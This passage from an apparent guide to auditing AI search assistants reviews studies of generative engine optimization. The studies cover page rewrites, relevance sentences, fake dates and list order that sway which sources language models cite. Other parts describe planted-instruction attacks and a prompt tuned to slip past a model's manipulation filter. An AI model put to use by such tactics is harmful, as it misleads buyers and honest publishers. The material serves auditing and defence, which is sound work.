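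In the audit of AI Overviews, two people reviewed 100 of the judge's verdicts, 20 for each of five labels, and agreed with 98. That figure overstates the judge's accuracy, because both errors were on claims it had marked as supported, which made up 89% of the full data but only 40% of the sample. Weighting the labels by how often they occurred gives an accuracy of 95.6%. With only 20 verdicts per label, even a label with no errors in the sample could have a true error rate of up to 14%. The model also split each answer into claims, but it missed about 17% of the facts, so the audit never checked them.

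Agreement rates can look high partly because of chance. The judge that Amani and colleagues used to rate answers on a scale of one to five came within one point of the human score 67% to 77% of the time, but random scores would do so 52% of the time. Models are more dependable on narrow tasks. Busch-Geertsema and colleagues asked a model only to extract the items that each answer listed, and two people who checked 180 answers found no errors in the first item.

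### A minimum audit

An operator could begin with the following design.

1. Before collecting any data, choose the main measure and the smallest change that would matter.
2. Draw about 50 questions from real logs and write three to five wordings of each. Don't invent the questions, because the prompts that researchers wrote themselves got more stable answers in the July data than the others did.
3. Ask each wording at least twice per sitting, on several dates over two to four weeks. With only one run per date, nobody can tell random variation from real change. Fifty questions in four wordings, asked four times on each of eight dates, make 6,400 answers per engine.
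4. Record the model version, search setting, language and location. Save the search queries, retrieved pages, context and answer, and report each engine separately.
5. Replay some of the saved contexts with the original page, with a plain version of it and with a neutral text of the same length. Shuffle the order of the sources.
6. Have people check a sample of the judge's verdicts, and keep adding runs until the margin of error is small enough for the decision.

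The most common mistake is to rank sites after a single run. In *Quantifying Uncertainty in AI Visibility*, Sielinski (2026) sampled three engines repeatedly and found that many apparent differences between sites were within the noise. Another mistake is to drop answers without citations, which would raise the page's figure in the earlier example from 0.63% to 1.5%. Counting a source as visible if it appeared at any time during the study also inflates results. In one set of AI Overviews that Mehri and colleagues collected, this rule counted 72% of query-site pairs as visible, although on average only 19% were visible on a single occasion.

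More questions cannot make up for too few dates, because an engine update can affect every question on the same day. Mehri and colleagues simulated a study with six dates and calculated its margins of error from the variation between questions alone. With 25 questions, the supposed 95% intervals contained the true value 76% of the time. With 1,600 questions, they contained it only 16% of the time, because the intervals were narrower but no more accurate. The calculation has to resample whole dates as well as whole questions.

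Before-and-after comparisons need unchanged pages as a control. Martinez describes a website where visits from ChatGPT grew 5.7-fold after the owner optimized some pages. Visits to the untouched pages grew 3.5-fold over the same period because more people were using ChatGPT.

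## Testing which wording and format sway a model

A controlled experiment avoids the problem of a growing audience, because the experimenter changes one page and asks the same question again with everything else fixed. Aggarwal and colleagues ran the first large experiment of this kind on a generative engine and reported visibility gains of up to 40%. Martinez complains that people often repeat this figure as a promise of a high ranking in ChatGPT.

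### Nine rewrites of one page

Aggarwal and colleagues collected 10,000 questions, about 80% of them requests for information, and set aside 1,000 for testing. For each question, they gave GPT-3.5 the text of Google's top five results and told it to answer only from those pages, with a citation after every sentence. They then picked one of the five pages at random, had GPT-3.5 rewrite it in nine ways, and replaced the original with each version in turn.

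The table shows the page's average share of the answer, measured by position-adjusted word count. With five pages, the average share is about 20%. Subjective impression is the score GPT-3.5 gave as a judge, rescaled to the same baseline.

| Rewrite | Share of the answer | Change | Subjective impression |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3 | | 19.3 |
| Quotations added | 27.2 | +41% | 24.7 |
| Statistics added | 25.2 | +31% | 23.7 |
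| More fluent prose | 24.7 | +28% | 21.9 |
| Sources cited | 24.6 | +27% | 21.9 |
| Technical terms added | 22.7 | +18% | 21.4 |
| Simpler language | 22.0 | +14% | 20.5 |
| Authoritative tone | 21.3 | +10% | 22.9 |
| Unique words added | 20.5 | +6% | 20.4 |
| Keywords added | 17.7 | −8% | 20.2 |

The 40% claim comes from the quotations. It means that a page the model had already received got a larger share of the answer, not that a search is 40% more likely to find the page or that 40% more readers will visit it.

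The two most effective rewrites added material the model could report. Making the prose more fluent was the next most effective, which suggests that presentation mattered too. Keyword stuffing, an old SEO technique, lowered the share to 17.7. Part of that drop may be noise, because an appendix table that gives the spread across five runs lists the share as 19.8 both with and without the extra keywords.

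The experiment did not strictly require the rewrites to be accurate. In one example, a page about robots and jobs became 65.5% more visible after the rewrite added a figure for the growth of robot use. An outsider could presumably do the same with an invented number.

Aggarwal and colleagues report no significant improvement from a persuasive and authoritative tone, although the Guardian's *The chatbot optimisation game* (2024) reported that authoritative language together with references, even incorrect ones, could raise visibility by up to 40%. Part of the confusion comes from the results table in Aggarwal's paper, which lists the authoritative rewrite among the "high-performing" methods. In the appendix, the rewritten text's share of the answer is 21.1 (±0.8), against 19.8 (±0.6) for the original, a difference that could be chance. The gain in subjective impression, from 19.8 to 23.1,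 is harder to dismiss, but GPT-3.5 assigned those scores.

Aggarwal and colleagues also tried optimizing all five pages at once. Adding quotations to every page cut the visibility of Google's first-ranked page by 22.9% and raised that of the fifth-ranked page by 99.7%. Adding cited sources cut the first page's visibility by 30.3% and raised the fifth's by 115.1%. The gains look much larger than the losses because the pages start from different shares. If the first page fell from 35% of the answer to 27%, it would lose 23% of its visibility, but the same eight points would double the visibility of a page that started at 8%. They hope that GEO could therefore help small publishers, but every page in their test was already in Google's top five.

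The researchers repeated the test on Perplexity, a commercial engine, with 200 questions. They could not choose which web pages Perplexity read, so they uploaded the texts as files. Quotations raised the share from 24.1 to 29.1, and keyword stuffing lowered it to 21.9. Citing sources raised the share to 26.8 but lowered subjective impression from 24.7 to 19.0. The test shows that in 2024 a commercial product responded to some of the same changes, but only when it was given the texts and did not have to find them.

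### Whose answer the model adopts

An assistant can quote a page at length and still reject its conclusion. In *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024) therefore gave models two conflicting passages and recorded which side the models took.

Wan and colleagues used GPT-4 to write yes-or-no questions on contested subjects, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They then searched Google for pages on both sides and cut each to its most relevant passage, about 365 words on average. The tests on Llama 2, an open model from Meta, used 238 questions and 2,208 passages. The models had to answer "yes" or "no" using only the two passages they were given.

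A passage's *win rate* is the share of its contests in which the model gives the passage's answer:

win rate = contests in which the model's answer matches the passage ÷ all contests against passages on the other side

Suppose a test pairs a passage that links aspartame to cancer with each of five passages that deny the link, and shows the model each pair in both orders. If the model answers "yes" when asked whether the link exists in seven of the ten trials, the passage has a win rate of 70%.

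Wan and colleagues then edited the passages, mostly with the help of another model. Some edits changed the style, for example by adding scientific references or making the text more confident, technical or objective. Others made the passages look more relevant to the question. The simplest of these added a sentence at the top stating that the text was about the question. Since almost any edit might change the result slightly, they compared each one with a control edit, which added a line at the end thanking the reader.

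The relevance edits raised the win rate well above the control. The style edits, including the scientific references, either made no difference or lowered the win rate. The most worrying relevance edit is the opening sentence, because it offers no evidence for either side. Another relevance edit inserted a sentence that made the passage's answer obvious, and its success is less worrying because a model can hardly adopt an answer it can't find.

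Among the unedited passages, those closer in meaning to the question tended to win more often with every model except GPT-4. The GPT-4 analysis used only 38 passages, so it is weak evidence that stronger models are less swayed by this similarity. All five models date from 2023 or earlier, and the passages came without web addresses or dates, which a real assistant would often have.

Repetition also matters when a model reads more than two pages. *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026) found that paraphrased copies of the same evidence could shift a model's answer when it was given a group of documents. Explicit conflicting evidence weakened the effect but did not remove it, and larger models tended to be more stable.

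### Why the two studies do not contradict each other

References helped only in the first experiment, and extra keywords helped only in the second. These results are compatible because Aggarwal and colleagues measured how much of the answer came from a page, while Wan and colleagues measured which page's answer the model adopted. For example, an answer about aspartame might spend three sentences on the experts that one page quotes and then side with the other page in the fourth.

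The tasks also favored different kinds of text. GPT-3.5 had to support every sentence with a citation, and a page full of quotations and figures gave it plenty to cite. When a model could answer only "yes" or "no", a quotation could help only as evidence. Extra keywords probably made a passage look more relevant without giving the model anything to report, which would explain why they swayed yes-or-no answers but didn't get a page more space in GPT-3.5's responses.

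Wan and colleagues showed a model one passage at a time and asked it to rate the source's credibility from one to five, with examples of a very low and a very high rating. The ratings had little correlation with the win rates. A model may therefore rate a page's source as unreliable and still follow the page, so an auditor has to test how the page affects the model's answers.

### Eighteen features, one at a time

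*What Gets Cited* (Vishwakarma, Kumar and Jamidar, 2026) describes a much larger experiment on newer models. The researchers, who work at the software company Sprinklr, gave each model two versions of a product review that differed in a single feature and recorded which version the answer cited first. They used the results to write a checklist for marketers.

The researchers began with 100 reviews in 50 product categories, which GPT-4o had compiled using web search. GPT-4o replaced brand and publisher names with invented ones so that famous names could not affect the result. It then wrote 80 pairs for each of 18 features, keeping the facts the same and the lengths within 5%. The researchers checked 300 of the 1,440 pairs and found no unintended differences.

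The researchers used three wordings of the question for each pair and ran each wording five times in each order. With 80 pairs, that makes 80 × 3 × 5 × 2 = 2,400 trials per feature and model. The test of list position had half as many because order was the feature being tested. Six models and 18 features gave a total of 252,000 trials.

The results below are odds. Odds of 3 mean that the model cited the first-named version before the other in 75% of trials, or three times as often as the reverse. Odds above 10,000 mean that it almost always did.

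| Comparison | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Kimi K2 Thinking | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On topic or off topic | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
| Listed first or second | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 | >10,000 |
| Dated 2026 or 2019 | >10,000 | >10,000 | 69 | >10,000 |
| Price or no price | >10,000 | >10,000 | 36 | 30 |
| Query terms or none | 9.4 | 17 | 16 | 40 |
| Confident or hedged | 599 | 754 | 11 | 4.8 |
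| Evidence or none | 8.0 | >10,000 | 46 | 2.1 |
| Neutral or promotional | 1.5 | 362 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Organized sections or dense paragraphs | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.3 |

Vishwakarma and colleagues call the first four features "gatekeepers" and write that their odds exceeded 100 in all six models, but their own table includes much lower figures, such as 6.3 for giving a price with GPT-5 Mini. All four features did have a significant effect in every model. The statistical software also gave warnings about some estimates, including the 362 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so only the large and consistent differences deserve much trust. None of these models is a current flagship.

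In the confidence test, GPT-5.2 cited the plain version first about 83% of the time. The hedged version put words like "might" and "possibly" around the product's specifications, which made the facts themselves less certain. The result suggests that hedging hurts a page, but it isn't evidence that a boastful page beats a plain one. So it doesn't necessarily conflict with the two earlier experiments, in which a more confident style had little effect.

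A new date is the easiest of these features to fake, because a publisher can change it without touching the review. GPT-5.2 preferred a recent date to no date with odds of 2.0, and no date to a 2019 date with odds of 1.5. It preferred the recent date to the 2019 date with odds above 10,000, although multiplying the first two odds would give only about 3. The effect of a feature can therefore depend on what the competing page contains. Perhaps the model uses dates mainly when it can compare two of them.

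The effect of list position was also far larger than Chen and Koudas found with eight real sources. The model had little reason to cite both of two nearly identical reviews, and about 86% of answers cited only one address. A strong tendency to cite the first page could hide a weak preference for a format. If a model always cited whichever version came first, each version would win half the trials and the odds would be 1, even if the model slightly preferred headings.

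### Format on live assistants

Evidence from live engines also gives little support to the usual advice about format, which typically includes adding a block of frequently asked questions (FAQ), a summary box, the author's details and *structured data* (code that labels a page's contents for machines). Chen and Koudas compared the citations of 12,038 pages over 90 days. Across websites, pages with an FAQ block had 18.1% more citations than pages without one. Within the same website they had 3.4% fewer, a difference that was not significant. The first figure is misleading because popular sites use FAQ blocks more, with the blocks appearing on 43% of pages in the most-cited quarter of sites and 23% in the least-cited quarter. Summary boxes, author details and structured data also lost their apparent benefit within a site, and headings, lists and tables had no reliable effect.

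A close match to the questions did hold up. Pages whose best paragraph matched a question better by one standard deviation had 15.5% more citations on average. Moore and Dunne (2026), in *What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?*, found much the same in about two million citations from ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews. In their data, a one standard deviation increase in overlap with the questions was associated with roughly 30% more citations, while an FAQ section or a summary made very little difference. Their questions all concerned business software. Both work for Discovered Labs, which runs a citation-tracking service.

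Moore and Dunne found that longer pages got somewhat more citations, but Chen and Koudas found that length had no effect. In the business-software data, pages about prices got around 31% more citations than comparable pages of other kinds, which fits the experiment on product reviews. But neither study changed any pages, so another difference between the pages might explain the results. A close match to the question may also have helped the search find a page without swaying the model that read it.

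### Turning an engine's preferences into rules

All these experimenters had to decide in advance which features to test. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) introduces AutoGEO, a system that looks for them automatically. For each question, an engine writes an answer from five pages. AutoGEO selects the two pages whose visibility in the answer differs most and prompts a language model to explain why the engine probably preferred one of them. It condenses the explanation into short observations and repeats the process for thousands of questions. A stronger model then merges the observations in batches into a single list of rules and removes those that are vague or unreliable.

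For general questions, the rules include stating the conclusion first, covering the subject fully, explaining causes, citing credible sources and keeping a neutral tone. For shopping questions, they also include giving model numbers, technical specifications, and pros and cons. Engines built on Gemini, GPT and Claude produced similar lists of rules, with a Jaccard index of 0.79 to 0.84. The lists for shopping and general questions overlapped much less (0.35 to 0.40), so an operator should test shopping questions separately.

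The engines may seem similar partly because the same Gemini models wrote and edited all the rules, and because the prompt for the explanations suggested factors to consider, such as completeness, structure and conciseness. These explanations are best treated as guesses to test, since models' credibility ratings were poor predictors of their behavior in the aspartame experiment.

Wu and colleagues tested the rules by having a model rewrite one of the five pages to follow them. The table gives the page's share of the answer before and after the rewrite.

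| Engine's model | Research questions | Aggarwal's questions | Shopping questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 20.2 → 43.8 | 19.4 → 34.9 | 18.3 → 34.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 19.5 → 35.5 | 20.7 → 26.7 | 18.3 → 30.6 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 20.2 → 30.5 | 19.3 → 22.3 | 20.7 → 23.5 |

On the research questions, the Gemini rewrite more than doubled the page's share. It also beat two attacks, modeled on those of Nestaas and colleagues, that planted instructions in the page and reached 31.2 and 30.7. Unlike those attacks, the rewrite contained no instructions for a filter to catch.

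The rewrites mostly did not harm the quality of the answers, and some scores improved, but there were clear exceptions. With Claude 3 Haiku, a score for how faithfully the answer used its sources fell from 96.5 to 85.0 on research questions and from 83.5 to 78.8 on Aggarwal's questions. With GPT-4o mini, a score for clarity fell from 66.1 to 54.5 on shopping questions.

Wu and colleagues also tried the nine original rewrites on the Gemini engine, using the same questions but pages from a research archive of the web. Quotations raised the share by 19% instead of 41%, and statistics by 2% instead of 31%. More fluent prose raised it most, by 22%. The ranking of the nine methods therefore depends on the model, the pages or both.

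Each AutoGEO rule also raised visibility when the researchers applied it alone, including the rule about organizing a page with headings and lists. Greater fluency may explain why that rule helped when other tests found no effect of format. A page that a language model has rewritten under any rule will probably be more fluent, and improving fluency alone raised visibility by 22%. To isolate the rule's effect, researchers would have to compare the page with a second rewrite by the same model that does not follow the rule.

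### How to test one feature

An operator who suspects that the assistant favors camera reviews that open by repeating the user's question can test this with the following procedure. It combines the best parts of these experiments.

1. Choose the outcome in advance. Here it is how often the answer recommends the reviewed camera first. Record citations and share of the answer as well.
2. Take about 60 reviews from the logs, each with its question and the other pages that the model read. Replace the names of brands and publishers with invented ones throughout.
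3. Write three versions of each review: one that opens by repeating the question, one that opens with a harmless sentence of the same length, and the plain original. If a model does the editing, have it process all three versions. A person should then check that nothing else differs.
4. Run each version with several wordings of the question and in different positions among the sources, and repeat each combination a few times.
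5. Run the test again with a rival page that also has the feature. The results for dates show how much this can matter.
6. Test the feature's removal as well as its addition. A review that loses its evidence may suffer more than one that gains extra evidence benefits.

Suppose the assistant recommends the camera first in 40% of trials with the plain review, 43% when the review opens with the harmless sentence, and 55% when it opens by repeating the question. Repeating the question then accounts for 12 percentage points of the increase, not all 15, because any opening sentence would have added about three.

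The number of reviews matters more than the number of answers. With three wordings, two positions and five repeats, each version of a review produces 30 answers, so 60 reviews produce 1,800 per version. But answers about the same review tend to agree. If their correlation is 0.5, the 1,800 answers estimate how often the camera comes first only as precisely as 1,800 ÷ (1 + 29 × 0.5), or about 116, independent answers would. The auditor should therefore calculate one difference for each review and base the margin of error on those 60 differences.

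Someone who tests 18 useless features at the usual 5% significance level should expect about one to look effective. Any feature that passes needs a second test on fresh reviews, with the real names restored and the product's own instructions in place. The operator should repeat that test whenever the model changes.

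## Checking whether the gains survive retrieval and competition

In all the rewriting experiments described so far, the model was certain to read the changed page. On the open web, a search has to find the page first, and competitors may be rewriting their pages too. A gain measured in a fixed context could therefore disappear if the search misses the page or if competing pages improve as well.

### Six subjects and a different measure

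Most rewrites did little on a wider range of questions, even with retrieval guaranteed. *C-SEO Bench* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2025) used over 1,900 queries in six domains. For retail goods, video games and books, the model read about ten product descriptions and recommended five. For web questions, news and debates, it answered from five to eight pages on average. The researchers tested the stylistic rewrites from the original GEO experiment, a combination of them, and a summary for the model at the top of the page. They measured how many places earlier the answer cited a page after the rewrite.

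Puerto and colleagues report a significant gain with GPT-4o mini in only 3 of 54 combinations of method and domain. (Their results table lists ten methods, which would make 60 combinations.) The summary moved retail pages up by 0.36 places and video game pages by 0.24, and the combined rewrite moved retail pages up by 0.18. No method produced a significant gain in question answering, or in any domain with Claude 3.5 Haiku. Adding statistics moved pages down by 0.53 places on web questions and 0.80 in debates.

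These averages combine larger movements in both directions. The summary raised 26.2% of retail pages, lowered 12.8% and left 61.0% where they were. An outsider who tests each rewrite before publishing it can keep only the ones that help, and so gain more than the average.

Moving a page to the top of the context raised it by 2.77 places in retail and 0.70 to 1.89 places in the other domains. For these older models, a good search ranking helped far more than any of the rewrites.

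Puerto and colleagues reasonably attribute their disagreement with the original GEO results to the choice of measure, since a page can fill more of an answer without being cited any earlier. They also say that the original position-adjusted scores generally fell, but the published averages rose for eight of the nine rewrites.

### Rules of thumb against systematic optimization

In *E-GEO*, Bagga, Farias and colleagues (2025) matched each of 7,151 requests for product recommendations from a Reddit forum with ten Amazon listings. GPT-4o rewrote one listing according to one of 15 common rules of thumb, then ranked all ten. Ten of the rules made little difference or lowered the listing's rank. The best rule, which was to stress a product's advantages over its rivals, raised the listing by 0.71 places on average, while an advertising style lowered it by 0.43.

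The researchers then had a model repeatedly revise each rewriting prompt after seeing how far the previous version had moved the listings. All 15 optimized prompts raised the listings, by 0.68 to 1.61 places, including one whose original version had turned each listing into a short story and lowered the listings by 4.03 places. The prompts also became more alike. Most told the model to anticipate what the buyer wanted, and 12 of the 15 told it to preserve the facts.

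Optimization looks less impressive in a revised version of the study, which used 13,746 queries and newer models. On average, 11 of the 15 rules did worse than a one-line prompt. Optimization improved 63 of the 75 combinations of prompt and ranking model. But when GPT-5 did the ranking, the best optimized prompt beat the one-line prompt by only 0.11 places, barely more than the margin of error.

Bagga and colleagues also told the ranking models to flag and demote manipulative listings. At first, every training model flagged all the listings that used extreme superlatives, and GPT-5 moved them down by 4.14 places. The researchers then optimized the prompt used to write those listings so that they would gain rank without being flagged. The models flagged fewer than 8% of the new listings, and GPT-5 moved them up by 0.52 places. The optimized prompt called for a neutral tone without exaggeration,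 so Bagga and colleagues conclude that the models reward better content, not manipulation. But a listing with a neutral tone can still make false claims, and the result shows that an attacker can learn to write text that this kind of filter misses.

The same ten listings stayed in the context throughout. Bagga and colleagues argue that rewriting a listing without changing its meaning should hardly affect whether a search finds it.

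### Running the search again

That assumption failed in *SAGEO Arena*, at least for keyword search. The researchers collected 171,003 web documents for 2,700 queries. For each query, they ran the whole process and picked one of the ten pages that reached the model. They rewrote that page without using the query, put it back in the index, and ran the same query again. GPT-5 mini wrote the answers.

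The table shows the share of queries for which the chosen page passed each step. Labels are the page's title, description, headings and structured data.

| What the researchers rewrote | Top 20 in retrieval | Top 10 after reranking | Cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 58% | 100% | 50% |
| Body text, average of ten methods | 53% | 84% | 47% |
| Body text, AutoGEO | 37% | 58% | 39% |
| Labels only, average | 71% | 83% | 52% |
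| Body text and labels, average | 67% | 75% | 48% |

Rewriting only the body text therefore cut a page's presence in the retrieved top 20 by about 9%, its presence in the reranked top 10 by 16%, and its citations by 6%. The 16% figure probably overstates the harm to pages in general. Every chosen page started in the top 10, so presence there could only fall, and the test could not detect a rewrite that lifted a page from 11th place to 9th.

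Some rewrites ranked lower in retrieval because they replaced the words people search for. One changed "eating" to "alimentary routines" and "sleeping" to "somnolence". The new page meant the same thing but scored lower on BM25, which counts words shared with the query. AutoGEO, the optimizer from Wu and colleagues that did so well in a fixed context, made pages much longer and diluted their keywords. Its pages fell by an average of 22 places in retrieval.

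In the case studies, the reranker placed pages higher when a rewrite added material directly relevant to the question, and lower when it broadened the subject or moved the answer to a later paragraph. A drop of one place, from tenth to 11th, kept 5.8% of the pages from reaching the model that wrote the answer.

A rewrite can also help a page in retrieval but hurt it at later stages. The researchers gave the same rewriting task to three models. Llama 3.3 wrote short pages packed with keywords, averaging 296 words compared with 782 for GPT-5 mini. Its version ranked highest of the three in 42.2% of retrieval contests, compared with 38.0% for GPT-5 mini's. But it won only 13.0% of the contests at reranking and 7.0% in the final answers, because its pages often repeated the query's terms without answering the question.

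The size of the retrieval loss depends on the search method. When the researchers replaced BM25 with a system that compares meanings, body rewrites cut presence in the top 20 by only 2% on average. AutoGEO's loss shrank from 36% to 2%. In the replay by Chen and Koudas, shared words hardly predicted how ChatGPT ranked its pages, so a commercial engine may not demote rewritten pages as BM25 does. An operator has to test its own search system before counting on it to demote them.

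### Optimizers that target each stage

An outsider who knows about these losses can try to avoid them. *SAGEO Arena* tests a "stage-aware" prompt that puts important names and numbers in the labels to help retrieval, and the main claim at the start of the body for the later steps. It also leaves good passages alone and takes account of the page's subject. Presence in the retrieved top 20 rose from 58% to 75%, and citations rose from 50% to 58%. Even so, 20% of the pages dropped out of the reranked top ten.

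*Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2026) introduces AgentGEO, a system that repairs pages an engine did not cite. It compares an uncited page with a cited competitor, guesses why the engine preferred the competitor, edits the relevant part of the page and tries again. It changes about 5% of a page's content, compared with 25% for earlier methods. In 949 pairs of cited and uncited pages, a model attributed 65.5% of the failures to missing or unsuitable information, 23.6% to technical problems such as unreadable code, and only 5.4% to the way a page presented its information. Many of AgentGEO's repairs may therefore make a page more useful rather than exploit the engine's preferences.

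To include retrieval, Tian and colleagues had BM25 choose ten pages from a pool containing the target and 50 competitors:

| | Original page | After AgentGEO |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the context | 51.7% | 67.4% |
| Cited once in the context | 85.2% | 89.4% |
| Cited overall | 43.6% | 59.8% |

Most of the gain came from better retrieval. Overall citations also rose by 14.5 to 15.7 percentage points in three other settings with different numbers of competitors and places. These results show that rewriting a page's body need not hurt its retrieval, but the test may have been easier for the optimizer than a real engine would be. It had no separate reranker, the step where every method in *SAGEO Arena* lost pages. A model also wrote the test queries from keywords in each page's title, which makes word matches easier.

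Tian and colleagues also tested ChatGPT's web search with GPT-5 mini. It cited 39% of the original pages and 48% of the repaired ones. With 160 queries, the difference could still be due to chance. If the two sets of answers are independent, its 95% confidence interval runs from about −2 to 20 percentage points. The researchers also gave ChatGPT the pages' addresses, so the test did not show whether its search would have found them.

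Tests of newer optimizers do not always include a search either. In *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026), a rewrite raised the share of citations from 0.657 to 0.726, but the pool of retrieved pages stayed the same.

### When competitors rewrite too

Puerto and colleagues applied their two best methods to from one to all ten of the products competing for a query. As they applied a method to more products, the average gain fell steadily toward zero. Part of this decline is arithmetic, because in a complete ranking one product can rise only if another falls. If a method is applied to all ten products, the average gain must be zero, even if the method changes which product wins.

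*Beyond the Vacuum* (2026) measured a page's share of the answer, adjusted for position, while up to 80% of competitors optimized their pages. Every method became less effective as more competitors optimized. At 80%, a page that used a single rewriting method was less visible than an unoptimized page when no competitor was optimizing. A method that took competitors' pages into account lost the least, but its loss was still 11.4%.

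Widespread optimization can also help an established brand that changes nothing. In *Incumbent Advantage* (2026), models chose between one well-known brand with a neutral description and several fictional challengers. When one challenger used moderately authoritative language, it won about 80% of the recommendations. When nine did, they won only 6.2% in total, about 0.7% each, and the established brand won the other 93.8%. Perhaps the authoritative language was weaker evidence once every challenger used it. Stopping was still risky for a challenger, because in 1,414 trials where only some challengers had optimized, the models never recommended one that had not.

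The best evidence on current assistants comes from Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Do GEO Gains Survive the Live Web?*. For each of 80 fictional products, they published a plain original page and five rewrites, each made with a different method, on a live website. The six versions had identical specifications, and their prices differed by at most 0.2% from a base price. ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 Thinking and Grok then opened the six pages and ranked them.

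Pages revised by CORE, a method that rewrites a page according to the rankings it receives, came first for 76% of products on ChatGPT, 68% on Grok and 66% on Gemini, compared with the 17% expected by chance. The original page finished near the bottom, with an average place between 4.9 and 5.8 out of six. Wording can therefore still sway current models strongly when products are otherwise the same and the model reads every page.

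Kong and colleagues had tuned CORE partly on ChatGPT's own rankings, which gave it an advantage over the other methods on ChatGPT. The engines also agreed on the winner for only 49% to 66% of the products. Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the texts directly, usually ranked CORE near the bottom and chose the original text most often, for 45% of the products. The method that added statistics put unsupported numbers into all 80 of its descriptions.

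The order of the links also made a large difference. With equal prices, CORE came first on ChatGPT for 74% of products in one fixed order and 94% in the reverse. On Gemini, it came first for 83% in a shuffled order but only 24% and 29% in the two fixed orders. Position alone can hardly explain why two opposite orders both gave low figures, so something else may have changed between the runs. Although this test used live pages, it did not cover retrieval, because the researchers supplied the addresses.

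### How large the threat is

When tests include the search step, ordinary rewrites may gain few citations or even lose some. Optimizers that also target retrieval have gained 8 to 16 percentage points in research systems, but nobody has established a comparable figure for commercial search. In 45 studies up to July 2026, Martinez found no technique whose effect on whether engines find a page was stable over time and across platforms.

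The risk is greatest when retrieval is nearly certain, such as when a store's assistant chooses from a small catalog, when few pages answer a narrow question, or when a page already ranks near the top. The fixed-context figure is the relevant one in those cases. Competition limits what each seller gains, but it does little to protect an honest seller with a plain page, or a buyer whose recommendation now depends on which seller rewrote best.

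### Testing several levels of adoption

Martinez recommends testing with 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 100% of the competing pages optimized, and measuring the effect on the unchanged pages. An operator could take about 50 questions from its logs and find eight competing pages for each, some in the reranked top ten and some just outside it, so that the test can detect both gains and losses. It should choose the pages to rewrite at random, keep the rewritten versions in place as it adds more, and also test with only one page rewritten.

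At each level, the operator should run the test once with the same pages fixed in the context and once after putting the rewritten pages into a copy of the index and searching again. The difference between the two results is the effect of retrieval and reranking. As in the tests of single features, the operator should vary the order of the pages between runs and use a plain paraphrase by the same model as a control.

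Suppose an assistant recommends two of eight cameras, and the fixed-context runs give these invented results:

| Pages rewritten | Chance of recommendation, rewritten page | Chance of recommendation, unchanged page |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | | 25% |
| 1 | 40% | 23% |
| 4 | 32% | 18% |
| 8 | 25% | |

The first camera maker to rewrite its page gains 15 percentage points. When half the makers have done so, each adopter is only 7 points above the starting level, while a maker that changed nothing has lost 7. When every maker has done so, the average gain is zero, so the operator has to check the answers themselves to see whether the assistant now recommends cameras that fit the request less well and whether the pages still support its claims.

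Because one camera's gain is another's loss, the margin of error should come from the 50 questions, not the 400 pages.

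## Testing which sources a model favors

An outsider can also publish a page's text, unchanged, on a site that the assistant favors. Suppose an assistant cites a newspaper's review of a camera far more often than the manufacturer's page. The search may return more newspaper pages, or the model may give a text more weight when a newspaper's name is on it. The model may also have learned about the camera in training, so it searches for the camera by name and finds newspaper reviews.

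An operator can tell these explanations apart. The retrieval logs show how many newspaper pages reached the model. Swapping the publishers' names while keeping the texts the same shows how much the name alone affects the result. Replacing the camera's name with an invented one shows how much of the result depends on what the model learned about the camera in training.

### What assistants cite, compared with Google

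Marketers divide sources into a company's own pages, *earned media* (coverage by third parties such as newspapers and review sites) and user-generated content (posts that almost anyone can publish, as on Reddit). Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Engine Optimization*, put 1,000 requests for rankings, such as a list of the best smartphones, to Google and to GPT-4o with web search. They compared the sites in Google's top ten with those that GPT-4o cited. These are the US results:

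| Subject | Earned media, Google | Earned media, GPT-4o | User-generated, Google | User-generated, GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer electronics | 51.7% | 92.1% | 15.4% | almost none |
| Cars | 45.1% | 81.9% | 15.4% | none |
| Software | 45.4% | 72.7% | 10.9% | under 1% |

The tilt toward earned media is large, but the comparison doesn't show what causes it. The sources a Google search returned are compared with those GPT-4o cited after its own search, so the tilt could come from the search, the model's choice of what to cite, or both. Requests for rankings also favor review sites, because those sites publish rankings.

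The sources that assistants cited depended heavily on the type of question. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Shift*, put 300 questions about electronics to four assistants. Earned media made up 46% to 65% of the assistants' citations, compared with 41% of Google's results. For questions from users comparing products, that share rose to between 59% and 86%. For questions from users ready to buy, companies' own sites made up 52% to 68% of citations.

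Chen and Koudas collected 90 days of answers about home internet in 2026. In those answers, 64% of ChatGPT's citations went to the internet providers' own websites. Only 17% of Gemini's did, and Reddit alone received 13%. So an operator can't assume that its assistant favors earned media just because GPT-4o did in 2025.

Citations also understate how much user-generated content a model reads. In the ChatGPT replay, the model often received Reddit threads, but the odds that it cited them were 0.3 times the odds for other pages at the same rank.

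Assistants that cite established sites can still cite unreliable ones. In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) asked four assistants about 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked. They graded the cited sites using their own lists and ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which assesses news outlets.

| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Social media | Chats citing a disinformation site |
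|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 1.1% | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 1.8% | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 4.7% | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 4.3% | 15% |

GPT-5 cited about 20 sources per chat and Perplexity about six, which gave GPT-5 more chances to include a bad one. An assistant may also cite a disinformation site to refute it. On the war in Ukraine, the four assistants cited around 130 disinformation sources, roughly three quarters of them tied to Russian propaganda outlets. Vykopal and colleagues left unrated sites out of the credibility rates, so a site an outsider set up recently would probably not affect those rates.

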